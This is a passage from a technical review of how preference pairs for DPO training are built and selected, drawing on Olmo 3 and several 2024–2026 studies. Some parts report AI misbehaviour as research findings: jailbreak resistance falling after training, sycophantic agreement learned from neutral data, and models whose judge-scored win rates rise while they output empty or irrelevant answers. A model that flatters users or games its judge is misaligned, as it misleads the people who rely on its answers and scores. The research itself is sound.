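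Each scaled vector has a part that points towards the truth, of length $\alpha$, and an error part $e$ at right angles to it. With the subscripts 0 for the student, $c$ for the better teacher and $r$ for the worse one, training initially improves the student exactly when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, which is positive whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other, however bad both are. The right side is the harm if the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's error. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero. The proof therefore requires the teachers' errors to be unrelated to the student's, but it doesn't require them to cancel each other out.

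For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to improve the student. But the improvement can be tiny. If all three errors are exactly at right angles to each other, the formula implies that the student's accuracy peaks at only 80.2%. With unlimited training it would fall to 57%, below both teachers, because the simplified loss in the proof keeps moving the student in the same direction and has no reference model to limit how far it moves.

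The gain would be much larger if the two teachers' errors pointed in the same direction, because most of the error would then cancel in the subtraction and the student could reach about 87%. This may be a reason to take both responses from the same model family, whose members probably share many mistakes. But language models trained on similar text may also share mistakes with the student, which the proof treats as unlikely. The proof makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't show how much a language model should gain.

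### Olmo 3 and the number of pairs

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using this method in a full training pipeline for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers needed preference data for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The usual method, judging responses from many different models, was a poor fit because few open models of this kind existed. Instead, they used Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. They filtered only the chosen responses, because they thought a wrong answer could provide a useful contrast.

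The table shows averages over ten benchmarks from a test on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo model before this stage | 70.3 |
| After SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores, while DPO on the pairs raised the average by 2.6 points. This shows that responses can be useless as examples to imitate but still useful as one side of a comparison, though it is not a strict test of the hypothesis because Qwen3-32B was much better than the Olmo model. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. For the 32-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 also rose, from 66.2 to 70.7,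 and IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

For the versions of Olmo 3 that answer without long reasoning, the developers combined such pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. They first built the judged pairs with newer models and a better judge than the previous generation's data had used, but this brought no gain and even hurt performance. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving too little contrast. They then made sure every prompt had some responses from weak models, and used the worst response as the rejected one. They describe these changes as critical. Best-versus-worst pairing may therefore need a source of bad answers once the available models are all strong.

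*Olmo 3* reports that DPO performance does not rise steadily with the number of pairs, so the developers tuned dataset size as they did the learning rate. They used 200,000 pairs for the reasoning models and about 260,000 for the other models. Geng and colleagues similarly found that training on 100,000 to 200,000 pairs was usually slightly better than training on all 264,806.

Neither team established the cause. Both went through the data once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. If every pair pushes the model in roughly the same direction, extra pairs may push it too far, as in the bold-sections experiment. If so, stopping early should work as well as removing pairs, and the Olmo developers did find early stopping important. Adding prompts on a topic also didn't reliably improve scores on that topic. When the Olmo developers increased the share of programming prompts, programming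 scores fell.

### Weak pairs for reasoning

Lee and colleagues tested the hypothesis on mathematics with their 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. One dataset paired correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with its incorrect ones. In the other, the chosen solutions came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, with no check on whether any answers were correct. SFT on the chosen solutions helped with the first dataset and hurt with the second, but DPO produced similar gains with both.

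Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The team took solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model and built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. Training on any of the four raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse brought a gain, whereas reversed pairs always did harm in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

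Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That can't fully explain the gain, since solutions with wrong answers probably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on mathematical solutions, whichever one the label favours.

### What else the difference contains

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO does not separate the differences the developer wants from the rest. In safety tests, the Tulu model scored 90.1 on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) before preference training, and 74.7 after DPO on the 3B-over-1.5B Qwen pairs. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1), so these pairs favour responses from the less resistant model. This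 is probably only part of the cause, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original Tulu 3 data.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference pairs whose content is neutral. Its tests include pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B responses to Qwen3-0.6B responses.

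Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the most direct case against using two fixed models. Suppose that the chosen model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two responses, can identify the chosen one with accuracy

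$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, whether there are a thousand pairs or a million. Collecting more pairs from the same two models therefore doesn't remove the shortcut. If the pairs come from many models, the feature will sometimes appear in the chosen response and sometimes in the rejected one, so the shortcut becomes weaker. But it remains if better models tend to share the feature.

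The shortcuts can be large. In pairs where Qwen3-4B's response was chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. For two other pairings, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the chosen answers to school mathematics problems from formatting alone. It scored 83% for one pairing and 100% for the other, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

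They then trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the judged dataset and on versions that each took all their responses from one fixed pair of models. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairings lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The models learned to rank the fixed-pair data more accurately than the judged data, but this did not improve their benchmark scores. One would expect this result if they were learning style.

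As a partial remedy, the team drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores. The average gain rose from 0.82 points with fixed pairings to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. It rose slightly for a third model and not at all for a fourth. All the gains remained well below those from the judged data, so either a judge adds something that variety alone does not, or nine models are too few. Changing the models also changed the quality of the responses, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

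These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found fixed pairs as good as judged data for two models. The choice of pairing probably explains some of the conflict. In the successful 3B-over-1.5B data, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones on average, so favouring longer answers was not an obvious shortcut. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from OLMo pairings with almost no difference in length. Curci and colleagues also trained for a fixed 1,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues tuned the amount of data and chose the best of several runs.

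The Olmo developers got good results with Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, a pairing that did badly for Curci and colleagues. But they trained larger models and tuned the dataset size. For the models that answer without long reasoning, they also added judged pairs and removed chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens in length. A developer who relies on two fixed models should probably take similar precautions, and check the trained model for habits that don't show up in benchmark scores.

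## Selecting informative pairs against taking them at random

The Olmo 3 developers found that a larger training set doesn't reliably give a better model, so it may be better to train on a selected part of the data. Several researchers report that a well-chosen tenth of a dataset can match the whole. But a random tenth sometimes comes close too, so a fair test compares the selected pairs with a random subset of the same size. In such tests, removing pairs with doubtful labels often helps. Selecting pairs that are difficult for the model has given inconsistent results, and the broadest test of selection during training showed no consistent gain over random choice.

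### Five rules and one example

The simplest rule keeps the pairs with the widest reward margins, which are the least likely to have wrong labels. Other rules use the implicit reward margin, which is positive when a model's ranking of the two responses matches the label, near zero when the model scores them about equally, and negative when its ranking is the reverse of the label.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, looked for the pairs most worth paying people to label. They picked those with the smallest implicit margin, ignoring its sign because there was no label yet. A simple calculation supports this choice. Let $a$ be the size of the margin, and suppose that the model's predictions are well calibrated. The label then agrees with the model with probability $\sigma(a)$, and DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-a)$. It disagrees with probability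 $\sigma(-a)$, and the weight is $\sigma(a)$. The expected weight is

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a) + \sigma(-a)\,\sigma(a) = 2\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)$$

This is 0.5 for a margin of zero, 0.21 for a margin of 2 and 0.01 for a margin of 5. On average, the model learns most from labels it can't predict.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, apply similar reasoning to pairs that already have labels. They keep the pairs with the lowest implicit margins, counting negative margins as lower than zero. This selects pairs that a model ranks against the label before pairs with margins near zero, where its ranking is uncertain.

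Two other rules combine both margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward margin. The two margins are equal in the exact solution of the penalised problem behind DPO, so the difference estimates how much the model still has to learn from the pair. They ignore the signs to avoid pairs on which the reward model and the language model strongly disagree. In one such pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. The signed difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times its average for the dataset, whereas the difference in size is 0.7, below its average of about 1.3.

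Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, want both margins to be wide and positive. They convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combine the two:

$$P = \frac{p_1\, p_2}{p_1\, p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A low probability from either source pulls the result down.

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. Pair A has a reward margin of 7 and an implicit margin of 5, pair B has 4 and 0.5, and pair C has 5 and −4. For the last rule, suppose that the probability rises linearly from 0 at a margin of −10 to 1 at a margin of 10.

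| Rule | Values for A, B and C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Widest reward margin | 7, 4, 5 | A, C, B |
| Implicit margin closest to zero (Yang and colleagues) | 5, 0.5, 4 | B, C, A |
| Lowest implicit margin (Qi and colleagues) | 5, 0.5, −4 | C, B, A |
| Reward margin minus size of implicit margin (Huang and colleagues) | 2, 3.5, 1 | B, A, C |
| Highest combined probability (Deng and colleagues) | 94%, 72%, 56% | A, B, C |

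The five rules rank the pairs in five different orders, and the main difference is where they place pair C. This pair is valuable if its label is right, because the model then has a mistake to correct, but training on it does harm if the label is wrong. A developer can't determine from the margins alone whether the label is right.

The order under Huang and colleagues' rule also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores were doubled, A would overtake B. The value of $\beta$ matters too, because it scales the implicit margin. With a very small $\beta$, the rule selects the pairs with the widest reward margins, and with a very large one, it selects those with implicit margins closest to zero.

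### Choosing which pairs to label

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 other prompts. They used PairRM in place of human annotators. In one experiment they chose among the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, and in another they chose among prompts, each with a random pair. In both experiments, training on pairs with the smallest implicit margins gave better results than training on random pairs, and pairs with the largest margins gave worse results. The ranking was the same whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the final models.

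Adding some pairs appeared to make the model worse. When Yang and colleagues started with the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins and added the remaining 5,000, which had the largest, the win rate fell. When they started with the 15,000 largest-margin pairs and added the 5,000 smallest, it rose. Over three rounds of sampling and training, with 5,000 pairs in each, the model trained on small-margin pairs improved every time, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

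The expected weight of a pair can't fully explain these results, because the model was poorly calibrated. Its ranking matched PairRM's on 54 to 55% of the pairs with the smallest margins and on only 61 to 63% of those with the largest. The two rankings therefore differed on more than a third of the pairs with the largest margins, and pairs with this kind of mismatch produce large updates. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to pairs on which it is confident, but they didn't test this.

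A small implicit margin is also different from a small difference in quality. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and reward margins on UltraFeedback. The good results from training on pairs with small implicit margins therefore don't contradict the poor results that Kim and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues got from pairs whose two responses were similar in quality.

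The set-up also favoured this rule because PairRM both supplied the labels and was one of the two judges, so no label was wrong by its standard. GPT-4's verdicts give some independent support, but the risk of training on mislabelled pairs is greater in datasets where the labels come from a mixture of people and models.

### Difficult pairs or wrong labels

Qi and colleagues tested their rule on four such datasets, one labelled by humans and three by models. They calculated the implicit margins with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with DPO, then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on the selected tenth of each dataset. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

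| Dataset | Number of pairs | All pairs | Random tenth | Lowest implicit margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 385,000 | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.13% | 19.60% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.44% | 17.53% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.74% | 18.57% | 19.85% |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, although each difference could be due to chance. The random tenth averaged 18.1%, only 0.2 points below the full datasets, so most of the saving came from using less data rather than from the choice of pairs. On the Skywork data, selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything. Random selection would have been faster still, since the developer wouldn't have to compute margins.

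The theoretical argument for this rule has a gap. Qi and colleagues reason that pairs with small margins produce large updates, but they assume that margins aren't negative, and their rule selects pairs with negative margins first. The margins also come from a different model. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, regardless of its margin under another model.

They also varied the share of pairs they kept, from 5 to 50%, but only when training reward models on the SHP data. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

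| Share of pairs kept, lowest margins first | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 70.6% |
| 15% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 70.8% |
| 30% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 70.1% |

Training on a random 10% of the pairs gave 68.8% accuracy. With selected pairs, accuracy peaks at around 15% of the data but is poor at 5%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the 5% subset held about 19,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on only 6,100 random UltraFeedback pairs scored 70.2%. The pairs with the lowest margins may include many wrong labels, and adding the next 5% may have diluted them.

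Deng and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that such pairs can be harmful. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), and UltraFeedback. They calculated reward margins with a Skywork reward model. The labels had come from people or GPT-4, so the reward model could score the rejected response higher, making the margin negative. They calculated implicit margins with another copy of the Llama model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4, which are comparable only within a column.

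| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Highest reward margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Reward margins near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative reward margins | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
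| Highest combined probability | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

In Deng and colleagues' study, the pairs with the most negative implicit margins did 27 to 52 points worse than random ones on all three datasets. Qi and colleagues' rule selects pairs of this kind, yet they saw a small gain. The studies differed both in the model used to compute the margins and in the model used for training, and either difference may explain the conflicting results. However, a selector that has learned from only 2,000 pairs is poor at identifying wrong labels, so one would expect a better selector to find more harmful pairs.

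The training loss fell as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive, and stayed high only for pairs with margins near zero. So the model learned the negative pairs easily, but what it learned from them was bad.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (2025) argues that overly difficult pairs hurt training. Qi and colleagues compared their own rule with this paper's method, which they describe as favouring pairs that the model separates widely and on which the reward model is certain. After DPO, the method's length-controlled win rate was no higher than random selection's on any of the four datasets, and 2.1 points lower on Skywork. For training reward models, however, it beat random selection on all four, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The DPO results are weak evidence against the method, because researchers rarely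 tune a competing method as carefully as their own. Deng and colleagues' results are more consistent with the claim that difficult pairs hurt training, at least if "difficult" includes pairs that a model ranks against the label.

Neither margin was reliable by itself. Pairs with the highest implicit margins did worse than random pairs on the summaries, and pairs with the highest reward margins brought no gain on HH. Combining the two margins worked on all three datasets. This is a good reason to check labels against two independent sources, since comparing them can reveal mistakes in either one.

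The combination also worked in a setting close to the usual pipeline. Deng and colleagues took best-versus-worst pairs from five Llama-3-8B-Instruct responses scored by PairRM, and kept the 10% of pairs with the highest combined probability. Training on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.36%, compared with 31.51% for a random 10% and 32.31% for all pairs. Two responses that one reward model scores furthest apart can get similar scores from another, so a second reward model is useful even after best-versus-worst pairing. In three other combinations of model and data, the selected 10% beat a random 10% by 7 to 10 points and the full data by 1.4 to 2.2 points.

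The advantage of selected pairs over the full data may shrink for larger models. It was 6.5 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 points for one with 14 billion, although the larger model's raw win rate still rose by 2.9 points. Deng and colleagues didn't train these two models on random subsets, so part of the gain may come from using less data. They trained every model for two passes, so a model trained on all the pairs received ten times as many updates.

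Huang and colleagues report that their rule outperformed both the reward margin and the implicit margin when they kept the top 40% of pairs for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels in pairs selected with the signs ignored than in pairs selected with signs. Both findings support avoiding pair C in the example above. Researchers still disagree about whether to prefer pairs the model already ranks correctly, as Deng and colleagues do, or pairs it is unsure about. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, pairs with implicit margins near zero performed slightly worse than random pairs on all three datasets, while Yang and colleagues found the reverse. More reliable labels in Yang and colleagues' experiment would explain the difference, because a pair the model is unsure about is useful only if its label is reliable.

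### Eighty times fewer pairs

In an experiment in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, stricter selection removed nearly all the data with no visible loss. The paper studies Direct Nash Optimization, which aims for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. In practice, the method repeats rounds of sampling, rating and DPO training. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response and rated it alongside the model's own responses on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers required the chosen response to score at least 5 and varied its minimum lead over the rejected one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds at each minimum lead.

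| Minimum rating margin | Pairs selected | Updates (estimate) | Mean rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 4,650 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 1,730 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 780 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 420 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 57 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

The win rates are against GPT-4o, which was also the judge, and each comes from a single run, so the spread of 2.4 points could be chance. The update counts are estimates that assume one pass over the pairs in batches of 32. The true counts would be higher where the researchers reused pairs from earlier rounds, and could be lower for the largest set, because they stopped each round after at most 2,000 updates.

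Raising the minimum margin therefore changed the number of pairs, the amount of training and the quality of the rejected responses at once. Wider margins may have made up for the lost data, or most of the pairs may have been redundant, in which case a random 1,815 would have done as well. The researchers didn't train on random subsets, so the sweep can't show which explanation is right.

The result for the smallest set is hard to take at face value. The study's standard settings raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates. If the sweep used these settings too, each round on the smallest set would have ended long before the learning rate reached its full value. A gain of 6.4 points over the base model's 31.71% win rate would be surprising after so little training. The sweep ran on its own scripts, so something else in that pipeline may have contributed to the scores.

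### What a filter does to the mix of tasks

A rule that ranks pairs by quality can also change which topics the data cover. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found this in *When Data Is the Algorithm* when building a new training set from five public ones, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses. In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the preference label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The fifth, which contained only programming tasks, had fewer disagreements.

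Their first filter kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one and had a high enough score. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in the Tulu 3 data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 53.96 for the Tulu 3 data. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 4.7 points, but it lost one or two points on competition mathematics, programming and IFEval.

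The filter had changed the balance of topics. Requests for information made up 48.6% of the Tulu 3 data but 28.5% of the filtered set, and the share of reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Djuhera and colleagues responded by adding 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs under looser criteria, then 3,000 with information requests and reasoning tasks. The Llama model averaged 56.04 with the final 190,000 pairs. All eight models they tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, did better when trained on this set than on the larger Tulu 3 data.

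This is good evidence that a smaller dataset can be better, but weaker evidence for any one filter. The new set drew on five sources, so it also differed in variety. Djuhera and colleagues decided what to add after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen, then reported results on the same benchmarks. This makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new tasks. They also report that filtering by quality, topic or reward alone was not enough. A developer who selects pairs by margin should at least compare the mix of topics before and after.

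### Random choice during training

The experiments so far used responses sampled before training or between training rounds. In online DPO, the model produces new responses and a judge labels pairs of them throughout training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether selecting informative pairs helps in this setting. It keeps the prompts, the number of labels and the number of updates the same, and changes only the method of picking pairs.

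The selection rule first takes the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those on which the model's responses are least predictable. Among the candidates for those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest implicit margins in absolute value. The alternative was to pick pairs at random.

Oh and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three kinds of prompts: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The judges included a small, old reward model based on DeBERTa, a strong Skywork reward model, the safety reward model Beaver, and GPT-5. After 625 updates, the same judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting SFT model. As a separate check, the team measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

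Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model, and selection had the higher rate in the other 10. Selection had the higher benchmark accuracy in 16 combinations and random choice in 11. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The table shows some of the larger ones, along with cases where both methods went wrong.

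| Prompts, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
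| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.63 | −9.40 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, DPO on the selected pairs did not improve Qwen2.5-7B, while DPO on random pairs improved it modestly. Results were similar with the two smaller GPT-5 judges, so better labels did not make selection worthwhile.

The clearest case for selection is Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts. Its average accuracy fell by about ten points or more with random pairs, under either the Beaver or the DeBERTa judge, but hardly changed with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may make training more stable for fragile models. But the last two rows of the table show collapses that selection didn't prevent, one in the same model and one where random pairs had worked well.

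The size of the variation suggests that each large average loss comes from one run out of three in which the model collapsed. If so, about 6 of the 81 runs with random pairs collapsed, compared with about 3 of the 81 with selected pairs. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, so testing whether selecting pairs helps prevent collapse would require many more seeds.

### Win rates that rise as the model gets worse

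The collapses also show how misleading a win rate can be when the same judge supplies the labels and scores the results. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 updates. After 500 updates, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate over the SFT model had risen from 50% to more than 70%. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, so a safety judge may well score it above a poor attempt to help.

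A Llama model trained with the DeBERTa judge failed differently, writing fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the prompt. For example, when asked what naphthalene does, it replied with a remark about an election.

Less dramatic damage can be easier to miss, because the win rate can be high even when benchmark accuracy falls. With the DeBERTa judge and random pairs, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 97.9% on harmlessness, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points, with little variation between seeds. Selected pairs gave almost the same win rate, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. On helpfulness prompts, the same judge produced high win rates and slightly better accuracy, so a weak judge isn't always harmful.

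This also matters for the other evidence on selection, from Yang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, who relied mainly on win rates. In most of their experiments, both groups used a judge, GPT-4, that hadn't labelled the selected pairs. This makes simple exploitation of the judge less likely but doesn't rule out a loss of ability on tasks outside the benchmark.

### The cost of selection and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested

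A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with selection (181 seconds, compared with 9 without). Most of the extra time went on generating and scoring candidates that the model never trained on. When a reward model supplies labels almost for free, a developer could use this time to train on many more random pairs. If people have to label the pairs, three minutes of computation may cost less than the labels it saves, but only if the selected pairs are better than random ones.

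Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and there are reasons to expect it to do badly. They describe it as based on uncertainty, but its second step selects the pairs that the model separates most confidently. In the earlier example it would rank the pairs A, C, B, the reverse of Yang and colleagues' order. It also doesn't distinguish A from C, so it selects pairs with wide margins whether the model ranks them correctly or wrongly. Yang and colleagues had already found that choosing the pairs with the largest implicit margins was worse than choosing at random. Oh and colleagues' result agrees with that finding, and leaves open whether choosing pairs with small margins, or checking pairs with a second reward model, would beat random choice in online training.

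## Whether the chosen response limits what the model can learn

Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen responses as a ceiling on what DPO can achieve, and call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a trained model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues argue that a model can surpass its chosen responses because it learns from how they differ from the rejected ones. Both groups accept that better chosen responses can help, so evidence that they do can't show which view is right. Testing for a ceiling requires comparing the trained model's responses with the chosen ones.

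### What the formula allows

The argument for a ceiling starts from Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$$

This equals the distribution of chosen responses when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, but not in general.

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt are 60% bad, 30% fair and 10% good. The rejected responses have the same distribution, while the chosen ones are 30% bad, 40% fair and 30% good. The ratios of chosen to rejected frequency are 0.5 for bad responses, 1.33 for fair ones and 3 for good ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises these ratios to the tenth power, which gives good responses a weight of 59,049 and bad ones a weight of about 0.001.

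| Distribution | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected responses | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chosen responses | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 9.5% | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, the optimal policy writes good responses 99.9% of the time, even though only 30% of the chosen responses are good. The formula therefore does not always limit the policy to the average quality of the chosen responses.

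Passing that average doesn't require a small $\beta$ either. If the pairs and $\beta = 1$ stay the same but the starting model is stronger, with responses that are 20% bad, 30% fair and 50% good, then both the chosen and the rejected responses are worse on average than the model's own. The optimum is 5% bad, 20% fair and 75% good, whereas the optimum for SFT on the chosen responses is only 30% good. Geng and colleagues describe this situation, and the formula behind the ceiling argument predicts an improvement.

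The formula does impose a narrower limit, because it can't raise the probability of a kind of response that the reference model never writes. It also gives zero probability to any kind that appears only as rejected. A policy can still do better than the average chosen response by writing the best kinds more often.

The formula also assumes an unrestricted policy trained to the optimum, so the 99.9% is not a forecast for a real run.

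A ceiling does appear when the model keeps supplying new rejected responses during training. Once it writes good responses more often than they occur among the chosen ones, DPO starts pushing it away from them. Setting $\pi_l$ equal to the trained policy and solving gives

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

In the first example, with $\beta = 0.1$, this policy writes good responses 28% of the time, just under the 30% of chosen responses that are good. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' proof that this form of DPO approximates SFT. The usual pipeline samples its rejected responses before training, so this limit doesn't apply within a round.

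### Models that outscored the source of their chosen responses

Geng and colleagues' Tulu model scored higher on GSM8K and IFEval than weaker models that had written the chosen responses it was trained on. The table also shows results from three other tests.

| Test | Source of chosen responses | Source's score | Tulu before | Tulu after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
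| AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | 12.2 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| PopQA | Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen 2.5 3B | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the test Pan and colleagues mainly rely on, the trained model scored twice as high as the source model, whose responses it had learned to prefer. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the trained model improved slightly even though the source model scored far lower. But a strong source model doesn't guarantee a gain on the tasks it is good at. In the last row, the Qwen model was better than the Tulu model at programming, yet the Tulu model's programming score fell.

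In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as good overall as the Tulu model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, ran a stricter test, using only sources weaker than the model being trained. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers to 7,473 school mathematics questions, using three pairings, such as Qwen3 4B's answers preferred over Qwen3 1.7B's. The best single pairing raised the average on four reasoning tests by 4.7 points. Training a separate update on each pairing and merging the three raised it by 6.8 points.

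Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions that require a search tool. The best single pairing produced a gain of 3.0 points, and merging four updates produced a gain of 7.3. SFT on the chosen responses from Qwen3 4B made the model worse. For these tasks, the researchers replaced DPO with ORPO, which includes a supervised term, because DPO had cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. The search results are therefore less direct evidence about DPO.

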